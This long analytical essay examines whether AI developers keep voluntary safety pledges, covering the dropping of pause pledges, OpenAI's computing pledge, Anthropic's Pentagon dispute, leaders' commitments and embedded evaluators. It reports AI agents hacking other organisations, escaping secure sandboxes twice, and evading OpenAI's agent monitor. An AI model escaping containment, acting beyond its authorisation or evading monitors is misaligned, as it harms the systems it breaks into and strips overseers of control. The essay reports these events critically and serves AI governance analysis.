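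The institute also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models neared a danger threshold. Some had made their pledges depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a durable replacement.

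The grades are partly a matter of opinion. The experts could weight the indicators as they liked, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential. One indicator is whether a company endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence for now, which the institute organised, so a company can lose credit for disagreeing with the people who run the index. The institute also acknowledges that it has to assume companies' official reports are true. But the finding about pause pledges depends much less on opinion, because readers can compare the old and new policies themselves.

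Neither method gives extra weight to promises that were hard to keep. A company can score well by keeping twenty easy promises while dropping a hard one, even though the hard ones matter most for judging whether a restraint will last.

### OpenAI's pledge of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a "superalignment" team, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the researcher Jan Leike. The team's goal was to work out within four years how to align AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI pledged that 20% of the computing power it had already secured would go to this work over those four years.

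Chips were scarce, and any the team used were unavailable for training or running OpenAI's products. In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike left. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". Fortune then reported, citing about half a dozen unnamed sources, that the team's share had never come close to 20% and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. Less than a year after making the pledge, OpenAI broke up the team and moved its remaining members to other research groups.

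The evidence comes from a departing leader and anonymous sources, and OpenAI had published no figures that outsiders could check. The pledge's wording also leaves unclear what would have counted as a breach. If OpenAI had 100 units of computing power in July 2023 and its capacity doubled every year, it would have 100 + 200 + 400 + 800 = 1,500 unit-years over four years. If the pledge meant 20 units in each of those years, the team would get 80 unit-years, or about 5% of the total. If it meant a fifth of one year's capacity spread over four years, the team would get 20 unit-years, or about 1.3%. Many people who heard "20%" probably thought it meant a fifth of all OpenAI's computing power.

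On either reading, the pledge should have become easier to keep as OpenAI grew, whereas a promise to pause becomes harder. It still seems to have failed in its first year, when it was hardest to keep. Keeping it meant repeatedly taking chips away from a product team, and no outsider would notice if that didn't happen. OpenAI came first in Wang and colleagues' study, which covers these months. The computing pledge wasn't one of the White House commitments that the study scored, so breaking it didn't lower OpenAI's score.

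### OpenAI's competitor clause and the pause of August 2026

In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, that lets it adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, publicly announce the adjustment, and judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also stay more protective than the other developer.

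The last condition prevents an unlimited race to the bottom, but it lets the least careful company set the level for everyone else. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards rate 8 out of 10 and a careless rival releases a similar model with safeguards that rate 2. OpenAI could drop to 3 and still be more protective than the rival. A third company with the same kind of clause could then cite both of them to justify weakening its own safeguards. The condition about overall risk is meant to stop this, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met that condition, and once a rival has released a model, OpenAI could easily argue that the danger is already out there.

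In August 2026, by contrast, OpenAI slowed its own development. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). When OpenAI published this account on August 18, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, as were many other jobs that staff were moving to more secure computers. Besides the attack, OpenAI cited early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for hacking ability. Under the framework, a model at that level needs safeguards during development, not only before release.

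OpenAI was therefore acting partly on its framework. But it made the changes just after its agents had attacked another company, and it described some of the changes as going beyond the framework. It might have paused out of embarrassment even without a written policy. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes a White House official saying that OpenAI volunteered its plan to delay the model. The article also suggests that no leading developer had previously committed to slowing one of its own models because of hacking risks.

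The sacrifice was real but limited. OpenAI reported "great cost and delays", and estimated that monitoring its models adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run them. The delay to Astra lasted a few months at most, since OpenAI announced a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November. Karnofsky had predicted that no frontier company would slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like Anthropic's. The August pause is the best evidence so far against that prediction, but it doesn't refute it, because the pause was short and followed an accident.

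Not all of OpenAI's rivals treated the pause as an opportunity. Two weeks later, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic had temporarily paused some of its advanced training too. Both companies' agents had just broken into other people's systems, which probably made it easier for each company to believe that the other was worried.

### Google's late safety report

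In 2023, Google promised the White House that it would report on its models' abilities, limits and safety tests. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, Google and the other signatories promised to be open about how they assess and manage severe risks, except where openness would increase the risk or reveal commercially sensitive information out of proportion to the public benefit.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, its most capable model at the time, on March 25, 2025. It published no safety documentation until April 16, when it posted a six-page model card summarizing the model's abilities and tests. One AI governance expert called the card "meager". Google published a longer report later that month. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul promise.

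Google replied that it was keeping its commitments. It had called the March version "experimental" and said it would publish documentation when the model became generally available. But within days of the release, anyone could use the experimental version for free. If a report is supposed to help people judge a model's risks, they need it when they start using the model, whatever the company calls that version.

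The Seoul text sets no deadline for reporting on a particular model and doesn't define "release". Google could therefore argue that it had kept its promise, while the parliamentarians could argue, with at least as much reason, that it had defeated the promise's purpose. Google was under ordinary competitive pressure. Companies were releasing new models every few weeks, and waiting three weeks to finish a document would have meant losing that time to competitors. Unlike the missing chips at OpenAI, the late report was visible to everyone, but this made little difference because nobody had agreed on what "late" meant and there was no penalty. Some laws now set deadlines for these reports.

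### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

The pressure in these cases came from competition or a company's own product teams. In early 2026 Anthropic came under pressure from the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic gave them looser rules than it gave ordinary customers, allowing uses such as offensive cyber operations. But it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing the limits.

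In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill without human control, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible. He offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

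On February 24, 2026, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, met Amodei and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for companies through which an adversary might sabotage military systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic provide Claude without the limits. The threats were inconsistent, because the second treated the company as essential to national security rather than a danger to it.

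Amodei refused publicly on February 26, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" accept. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The formal designation followed on March 3. Anthropic's agreement with the Pentagon was worth up to $200 million, but the company feared that the measures would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic because they were worried about being associated with it. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the ban.

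Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on August 27. She found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for publicly criticising it. The Pentagon had warned that Anthropic might alter or disable Claude during a military operation, but the evidence showed that the company cannot access a model once the Pentagon has it. Lin also noted that a senior Pentagon official had told Amodei on March 4, a day after the designation, that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

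Anthropic lost the other case on September 25, when a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's decision to exclude Claude under a 2018 law on the security of government purchases, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the judges voted two to one and quotes the majority's finding that the Pentagon had "ample support" for seeing a security risk. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* describes a hearing in May at which both judges who later formed the majority stressed that AI models are unpredictable, and one called Claude a "fundamental black box".

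On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Writing on November 20, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the full court to agree because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, two courts disagree about whether the government violated the Constitution. One has ruled for Anthropic against the sweeping bans, while the other has let the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work on them.

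The Pentagon's side has a reasonable argument, despite its insults. Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but a supplier that reserves control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty about systems the military depends on. Most people would not want a private company to decide during a battle whether the army may use its equipment. Pentagon officials claimed that Anthropic had suggested they call it in real time to request exceptions. That would be a good reason to choose another supplier, which Lin agreed the Pentagon was free to do, but a much weaker reason to stop contractors from buying Claude for unrelated work.

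The two limits also restrain less than they may seem to. The Future of Life Institute describes a strike that reportedly killed around 120 children. Asked about Claude's possible role, Amodei said he did not know how the military had used it, but that the use did not cross the company's red lines because a human had made the final decision. Hegseth had also told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. Although Anthropic kept two uses out of Claude's contract, it could not stop the military from pursuing them with another company's model.

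### Why some promises held

Anthropic's new Responsible Scaling Policy, which withdrew the company's promise to pause, took effect on February 24, the day Hegseth gave Amodei his deadline. In a single week, the same leaders gave up one restraint and risked billions of dollars to keep another. This is the most useful comparison in this record because differences between companies can't explain why the two decisions differed.

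The restraints differed partly in what they required Anthropic to give up. Anthropic could lose customers over its limits on military use, but it could keep training better models. A pause would have stopped that training, with no obvious end, while competitors continued theirs. A company that believes it must stay at the frontier to do any good will find losing customers much easier to accept than stopping training.

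The restraints also differed in what would happen if nobody did anything. The limits were already in Anthropic's contract, and giving them up meant signing a new one. OpenAI's computing pledge, however, would fail unless managers kept acting on it, and Anthropic's pause would have required people to stop work already under way. This suggests that a promise is safer when breaking it, rather than keeping it, takes a deliberate, recorded decision.

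Clear terms also helped. Anthropic had named two prohibited uses, and the Pentagon asked it to permit both by a particular hour, so the company could not give in quietly. By contrast, Google could dispute what counted as a release, OpenAI could leave open what 20% meant, and the old pause commitment depended on judgements about whether a model had crossed a threshold.

Publicity made it harder for Anthropic to back down, but Lin found that Anthropic's public criticism, more than its refusal, provoked the punishment. A company that had refused in private might have lost only the contract. Other companies may decide to keep their limits but stay quiet about them, which would make it harder for outsiders to notice if the limits disappeared.

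Anthropic was also in a strong position to refuse. It had plenty of other customers, and the government wanted its product badly enough to keep discussing its newest model, Mythos, within weeks of the ban. Lin's first order limited the damage before most of the feared losses could occur. A smaller company that depended on military contracts might well have signed. Even Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions before refusing to give up the last two, so its refusal shows how firmly it held those two but can't be generalized to its other restraints.

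OpenAI's August pause is a partial exception to this pattern because it interrupted the company's own development. But it came after the danger had become real, and much of it lasted only two weeks. None of these companies has yet kept a promise that required halting its main work for many months, without a recent accident to justify the halt and while rivals continued their own development.

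## Whether a leader's personal commitment can be relied on

Some people who no longer trust AI companies' written policies still trust the people who run them. They expect Dario Amodei of Anthropic, say, or Sam Altman of OpenAI to stop a dangerous project whether or not a document requires it. That trust makes sense only if four things are true:

- The leader sincerely intends to stop, and didn't say so only to please staff, customers or politicians.
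- The leader's judgement is sound enough to recognise the danger in time.
- The leader has the power to make the company stop.
- The leader will still be in post when the moment comes.

The commitment fails if any one of the four conditions fails, so it can be no more reliable than the weakest of them. An honest chief executive who misjudges the danger will carry on, and if the board dismisses a chief executive, the successor may carry on too.

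### Amodei's race to the top

Amodei has made the fullest case for trusting a leader who keeps building AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the chance of disaster from AI isn't fixed and depends on how people build it, so a careful company can reduce the danger from the whole industry by getting others to copy it. He calls this a "race to the top", meaning competition that raises safety standards, not a rush to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI.

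Amodei's main example is hiring. Anthropic adopts some responsible practice, and a candidate with several job offers chooses Anthropic because of it. Amodei then asks the recruit to explain that choice to the companies they turned down. Once a few recruits have done this, he writes, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have the same effect.

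This is a better argument than an appeal to good character, because it works even if the rival's chief executive doesn't care about safety, as long as the rival wants the same engineers. Amodei adds that Anthropic has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. In the best-documented example, it put billions of dollars at risk by refusing to drop its last two limits on military use.

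The hiring story comes only from Amodei. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, points out that people who want a job at Anthropic have a reason to praise whatever Anthropic is proud of, so its rivals may get an exaggerated idea of how much candidates care about it. He still thinks the effect is usually good. On the claim about lost revenue, he finds that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing at a cost and sometimes doesn't.

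The mechanism also works better for practices that are easy to copy. When Amodei announced in September 2026 that Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company, Altman called it a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same, ABC News reported. But a rival that copied a long pause would give up its position, and many of the engineers it hoped to attract want to work on the most advanced models.

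Amodei concedes that leading gives a company more influence over others but also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is therefore running two races, one to safety and one to superintelligence, and drawing its rivals into both. He considers this a bad trade because he thinks even Anthropic's standards fall far short of what is needed.

### Why incentives may outlast intentions

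Even a chief executive's sincere commitment to be careful may not last, because investors, competitors and staff with shares will keep pressing for speed long after it is made. The people who object most may also leave, which makes the next decision to go ahead easier. Shortly before the leaders called for a slowdown in September, an Anthropic researcher resigned with a warning about the threat AI poses to humanity.

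Eliezer Yudkowsky has long expected restraint to fail for reasons like these. In 2022 he argued that if the leading developer decided not to build a dangerous AI, several others could build one about two years later. Anthropic and three other companies have retreated from their promises to pause, which fits his view well.

A general forecast that companies will give way is easy to satisfy because it isn't tied to a date or a particular promise. It fits less well with Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms or OpenAI's decision to pause some training in August. Sceptics can reply that neither company gave up its place at the frontier, and the narrower prediction that companies won't do so has held so far.

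EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026) compares two earlier cases. In 1975, scientists working with new DNA techniques met at Asilomar in California and did much to keep their research from getting ahead of their understanding of the risks. Boeing hid the limitations of its 737 Max while trying to catch up with Airbus, and people died. The article concludes that scientific rivals may be able to restrain themselves but commercial rivals rarely do. Two cases can't establish a rule, but AI companies now look much more like Boeing than like the scientists at Asilomar.

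### Nine hours in September

Within nine hours on September 12, 2026, the leaders of four rival developers endorsed slower progress, as Berkowitz recounts in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026). Amodei published an essay at 10 a.m. Eastern time. An hour later Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the developer xAI, quoted it and wrote "Dario is right". Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m., and in an interview released that day he said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026. At 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind, said that the direction was correct but the details needed work.

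In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for changing course. AI had been speeding up AI research since about the summer, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that a more capable swarm of agents with similar faults could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months.

None of the four said how much they would slow down or by when. Anthropic committed on its own only to admitting the evaluators. Limits on the rate of progress came second in Amodei's plan, and he wanted companies and governments to agree on them together. That night David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, everyone would know it was either an election-season trick or "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to get rules that protect them from competitors.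 Altman said within days that OpenAI didn't need to wait for legislation.

Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that OpenAI's agents escaped from a secure sandbox again on the weekend after the pledge, and that the company paused training for the second time in two months. OpenAI had improved its security after the Hugging Face attack, but not enough to prevent this escape. The pause delayed its most powerful models, but by mid-November it was releasing new ones again.

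Musk's company SpaceX released Grok 4.7, its most capable model, nine days after he endorsed the slowdown. Deutscher (2026) reports in *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades* that, according to SpaceX, the model set records on two tests of whether an AI blocks dangerous requests about biology and hacking. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reportedly Renamed SpaceX AI Engineers' Group Chat* (2026) reports that by November SpaceX was also renting computing capacity to Anthropic and Google. SpaceX was therefore helping two of its rivals train models faster.

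Eleven days after Hassabis's endorsement, DeepMind's head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said Google's next flagship model was close to release, according to The Information's *Google Nears Release of Flagship Gemini 4 AI Model*. Google launched four Gemini 4 models between October 13 and November 18. In The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), Kavukcuoglu said a major reason for the faster pace was recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. Amodei had written that developers should pursue recursive self-improvement very carefully, if at all. Kavukcuoglu also promised to keep people in charge, and engineers still had to guide about 88% of code changes repeatedly.

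These releases don't clearly break the pledges. Amodei had said that pacing doesn't mean halting training, and a model released in October was mostly finished by September. But a pledge a company can keep while launching four models in five weeks restrains very little. The announced delays came from OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies Sacks had dared.

### Anthropic's delay and what it may achieve

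Anthropic had already slowed some of its work before the pledges. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that the company moved around 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy teams after its agents broke into other organisations' systems. Each reassigned team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its previous work.

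On November 30 Amodei announced three further steps. Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November until at least January. It had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research to make later models more capable.

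The training delay is mainly meant to improve alignment and the security of the model's weights. Amodei said that no incident had prompted it, which sets it apart from both of OpenAI's pauses. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that the delay will last at least six weeks and that Anthropic will extend it if the company isn't satisfied by January. Amodei called this a substantial concession because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

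The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects only a tiny delay in the arrival of dangerous AI. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives a median estimate of two to three days. The estimate comes from the group's computer model of how AI speeds up AI research. The model produces a wide range of possible futures, and in half of them the delay is shorter than the median. Lifland thinks the estimate is slightly too low.

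A six-week delay to one training run can set Anthropic back by only a few days because its research continues. Its staff and existing models can find better methods during those weeks, so the run that starts in January should make up much of the lost time.

The 14-day wait looks more useful in the same model. If a company kept it up while AI took over AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. The wait applies to each new AI model, and a model that arrives late is also late to help build the next. Amodei wants the law to impose a wait of 60 to 90 days. Lifland's group expects that to delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months, on the generous assumption that it applies to every small improvement from January 2027.

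Nobody has seen AI research automate itself, so these figures are informed guesses. The group also wants AI research to pause as soon as possible, so it may be inclined to judge smaller measures inadequate. Its ranking of the measures seems more reliable than the exact numbers, since it is easy to explain why a repeated wait would add up to more than a single delay.

The estimate also measures only time. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its weights harder to steal, the model it trains in January will be safer even if it arrives only three days later than it otherwise would have. The benefit then depends on how much Anthropic improves in those six weeks, which nobody outside the company can measure yet.

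The delay also looks modest compared with Amodei's own forecast. He had warned that agents might be able to take over the internet in six to twelve months. Six weeks is 12% to 23% of that period, and three days is less than 2%.

### Whether they mean it

Each of the four leaders had commercial reasons to endorse a slowdown. Doing so might prevent a stricter law, such as Senator Bernie Sanders's proposed ban on superintelligence. Expensive safety standards would also burden smaller competitors, and a pause would give companies time to earn back what they had spent. EconoTimes also suggests that safety could serve as an excuse for models that had stopped improving. That now looks less plausible, since METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier.

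The two executives whose companies were behind had the most to gain from a slowdown by the leading companies. *Not 'Used to Losing'* (Pearl, 2026) reports that in August Musk told staff at Cursor, a coding company that SpaceX had just bought for $60 billion, that xAI had "fallen behind". His record also suggests self-interest. In March 2023 he signed an open letter that asked for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and he incorporated xAI the same month. Google had fallen behind too, so Hassabis's endorsement required little sacrifice from his company, although he had already been open to a joint pause in January.

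Doubts about Altman go back to November 17, 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed him for not being "consistently candid" with it. He returned within five days. In 2024 Helen Toner, one of the directors who had voted to remove him, said that the board learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter and that Altman had given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. But a law firm hired by OpenAI's new board found that, although trust had broken down, Altman's conduct did not require his removal. It also found that the old board had not acted out of concern about the safety or speed of OpenAI's work.

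More detail came out in October 2025, when Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, testified under oath in a lawsuit Musk had brought. At the independent directors' request, Sutskever had written a 52-page memo, which he did not show Altman, accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying and of setting executives against each other. Most of the screenshots in it came from one colleague, Mira Murati, and Sutskever admitted that he had believed some claims without checking them with the people involved. His testimony therefore established what the accusations were and how seriously a close colleague took them, but not that they were all true.

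Actions that require a leader to give something up are better evidence of sincerity than statements or accusations. Altman has put off a stock-market listing and paused training twice, though each pause followed an escape that left him little choice. His company also seems to have given its alignment team far fewer chips than it had publicly promised. Amodei has risked losing government business and has delayed a model when no accident had forced him to.

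Even that six-week delay may not have hurt him. Anthropic had listed its shares on November 19, raising $81 billion, and they rose 15.9% on the day he announced the delay. One day's price can reflect many things, but investors didn't treat the delay as a serious loss.

An earlier proposal from Anthropic drew suspicion because of its timing. *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, on techtrenches.dev, points out that on June 4, three days after filing to go public, the company published a report saying it would pause only if its competitors verifiably did the same. The timing proves little, because someone who believed that pausing alone would achieve nothing would make the same offer whether or not they were about to sell shares.

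On this evidence, Amodei is probably sincere, at least about commitments that require no greater sacrifice than he has already made. Altman's record is mixed, and Musk has given the least reason to believe him.

### Whether they would recognise the danger

Amodei opposes stopping AI development because he believes people can build it safely. He writes that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This is the strongest personal promise any of the four has made, and it depends entirely on what he believes.

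He also writes that the right choices can make the risks "very small". Lifland's group disagrees. It thinks getting the risk that low would take many years of slower progress, far longer than America's lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. If the group is right, Amodei could keep his promise and still build something catastrophic, because he would never believe he should stop.

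In Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), Altman sets a condition that sounds firmer. He says that OpenAI should not train or deploy a model without a credible case that it can control and monitor the model and keep it aligned with what people intend. But OpenAI decides whether its own case is credible. It published its improved safeguards on August 18 and apparently judged them good enough to continue, but its agents escaped again about a month later. The second escape is also some evidence against the view that ordinary engineering faults explained the first one.

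On November 30, hours after Amodei's announcement, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how intelligent AI may become compared with people. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* presents these limits as a way to preserve human freedom while continuing to build smarter AI. According to Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, Altman added that the limits could rise as people become more capable and confidence in safety measures grows.

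The proposal suggests measuring progress by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. In a short commentary, *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) calls the whole plan a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is too harsh if someone independent decides when to raise the limits, but if the companies decide, limits that rise with their confidence will stop them only when they already want to stop.

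Amodei has at least shown that evidence can change his mind. In 2023 he thought slowing down made little sense, because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. By September 2026 he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He also wrote that every developer should act as if the Hugging Face attack had happened to them, rather than treating it as one competitor's failure.

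However, it took a real attack to convince him, and he was lucky that it did little damage. Holden Karnofsky has described the pressure inside Anthropic to conclude that models had not crossed a danger threshold, and a chief executive presumably feels at least as much. Of the four conditions, sound judgement has the least evidence. No leader has yet stopped a major project because of a danger that had not already appeared in an accident or test.

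### Whether they could make the company stop

People often take the events of November 2023 at OpenAI to show how powerful a chief executive is. OpenAI's board controlled the company on behalf of a non-profit, and its directors had a duty to the organisation's mission instead of to investors. Four of the six directors voted to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered them jobs. Ilya Sutskever, who had voted for the removal, signed it too. He later testified that he hadn't expected staff to feel strongly either way.

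Altman got his job back at OpenAI because employees and investors wanted what he wanted. Staff were about to sell shares at a valuation of roughly $86 billion, and his removal put that sale in doubt. A leader who tried to halt the company's main work would be asking the same groups to accept a loss. The crisis is good evidence that a board can't easily remove a popular chief executive who wants to continue that work, but it does little to show that a chief executive could make everyone stop.

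Employees might be more willing to stop now than they were then. Several who spoke to Axios in November 2026 feared that executives would choose profit over safety, so at some companies the staff may be more cautious than their leaders. But employees also own shares, and nobody knows how many would support a year-long halt.

A stock-market listing adds owners who bought their shares to make money. Altman seems to see this as a constraint, since he said that OpenAI had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. Anthropic went ahead with its listing, but it is a public benefit corporation, so its directors can legally weigh its stated mission against shareholders' profits. This gives Amodei some room. His six-week delay came eleven days after the listing, and the share price suggests that investors will tolerate a delay of that length, though they might not tolerate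 one that let a competitor take Anthropic's customers.

Hassabis has much less control. He handed over day-to-day management of DeepMind on August 5, according to 凤凰网's *从研究实验室到AI产品工厂，DeepMind正在改变谷歌* (2026), a Chinese news report. When he endorsed the slowdown five weeks later, he was DeepMind's chair and the chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet, but Kavukcuoglu was running the laboratory. Alphabet, which plans to spend nearly $205 billion on infrastructure this year, can overrule them both. In 2021 Google rejected DeepMind's request for a more independent legal structure, which the laboratory's founders had sought for years.

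Mustafa Suleyman, another of those founders, is in a similar position at Microsoft. In December 2025 he promised that the company would stop developing any AI system that was at risk of escaping human control. This fits what he has argued since 2023, so he probably means it. But he didn't say what test would show this risk, and he reports to a chief executive who could overrule him. Even if he stopped his own division's work, Microsoft would still own a large share of OpenAI and could keep selling other companies' models.

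Musk probably has more control over his company than anyone else discussed here. The release of Grok 4.7 is telling because he can't plausibly blame a board for it.

### Whether they will still be there

A leader's personal promise holds only while the leader keeps the job. If a leader has a 10% chance of leaving each year, the chance that they are still in charge after five years is 0.9^5, or about 59%. At 20% a year, it is about 33%. These rates are invented, but the record gives no reason to think the real ones are negligible. Altman lost his job for five days with almost no warning, and Hassabis gave up running DeepMind a month before he backed a slowdown.

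The risk of dismissal also depends on what the leader does. A board has little reason to replace a chief executive over a six-week delay that investors like. It has far more reason when a pause has lasted a year and a competitor is taking the company's customers. A leader is therefore most likely to be dismissed during the long, expensive pauses that would matter most.

Suleyman's career shows how soon a leader can leave a company after making a promise on its behalf. In July 2023 he ran a start-up called Inflection and joined the White House commitments on its behalf. In March 2024 he left for Microsoft and took most of the staff with him. Inflection's promises still stood, but most of the people who were going to keep them had gone. His later promise about runaway AI has the same weakness, because a successor at Microsoft could drop it without breaking their own word.

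## What could make safety restraints hard to remove

A company that weighs only gains and penalties will keep a promise as long as the expected penalty for breaking it exceeds the gain. Outsiders can therefore make a restraint harder to remove by detecting breaches more reliably, raising the penalty or reducing the gain. They can also give the decision to someone who doesn't share in the gain. By December 2026, companies and governments had tried all four approaches, mostly for less than a year.

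### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a developer with nearly the same access as an employee. Outside testers used to get little more than the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack, because that behaviour arose much earlier in development. Much of the danger also depends on how a company runs its models, such as whether it monitors all of them, and nobody can learn that from the finished model.

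Outside access has already exposed weaknesses of this kind. METR reported in October 2026 that two researchers had spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents. They found several ways for an agent to evade it and learned that OpenAI was not monitoring reinforcement learning runs when the tests began. OpenAI has since started monitoring these runs for its most capable models.

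Anthropic has gone furthest in giving outsiders access. In October, six METR employees began working in its offices. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, they can use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk assessors do. METR publishes its findings, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require redactions in predefined categories of sensitive information, but it decides what falls into those categories.

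In August Anthropic reported publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR's access let it read the private version of that report, which included a central estimate the public had not seen. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that this estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought it more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of the company's main indicators implied 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's July models posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

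Readers can't check most of the evidence for METR's wider conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of what the evaluators had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up. METR had the right to disclose this and published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. It describes Anthropic's right to redact as covering any non-public information, which sounds much broader than the categories announced three weeks earlier.

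The number of redactions is a poor measure of independence, though. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under older terms that let Anthropic veto the whole review. Anthropic removed nothing, but the reviewers had relied on a single internal document, so they had learned much less that Anthropic might want to hide.

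Sam Altman promised in September that OpenAI would give evaluators "employee-like access" too. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, offers less. The participants are METR, Apollo Research, the non-profit lab Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside models. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the evaluators to delay publication. A report delayed by a few months may describe a model that OpenAI has already replaced.

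Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months inside OpenAI. Under the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI can't demand a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) adds that if an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. A critic NPR interviewed says that none of the four organisations can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. An engineer who thinks managers are ignoring a safety rule is unlikely to say so in a conversation those managers know about.

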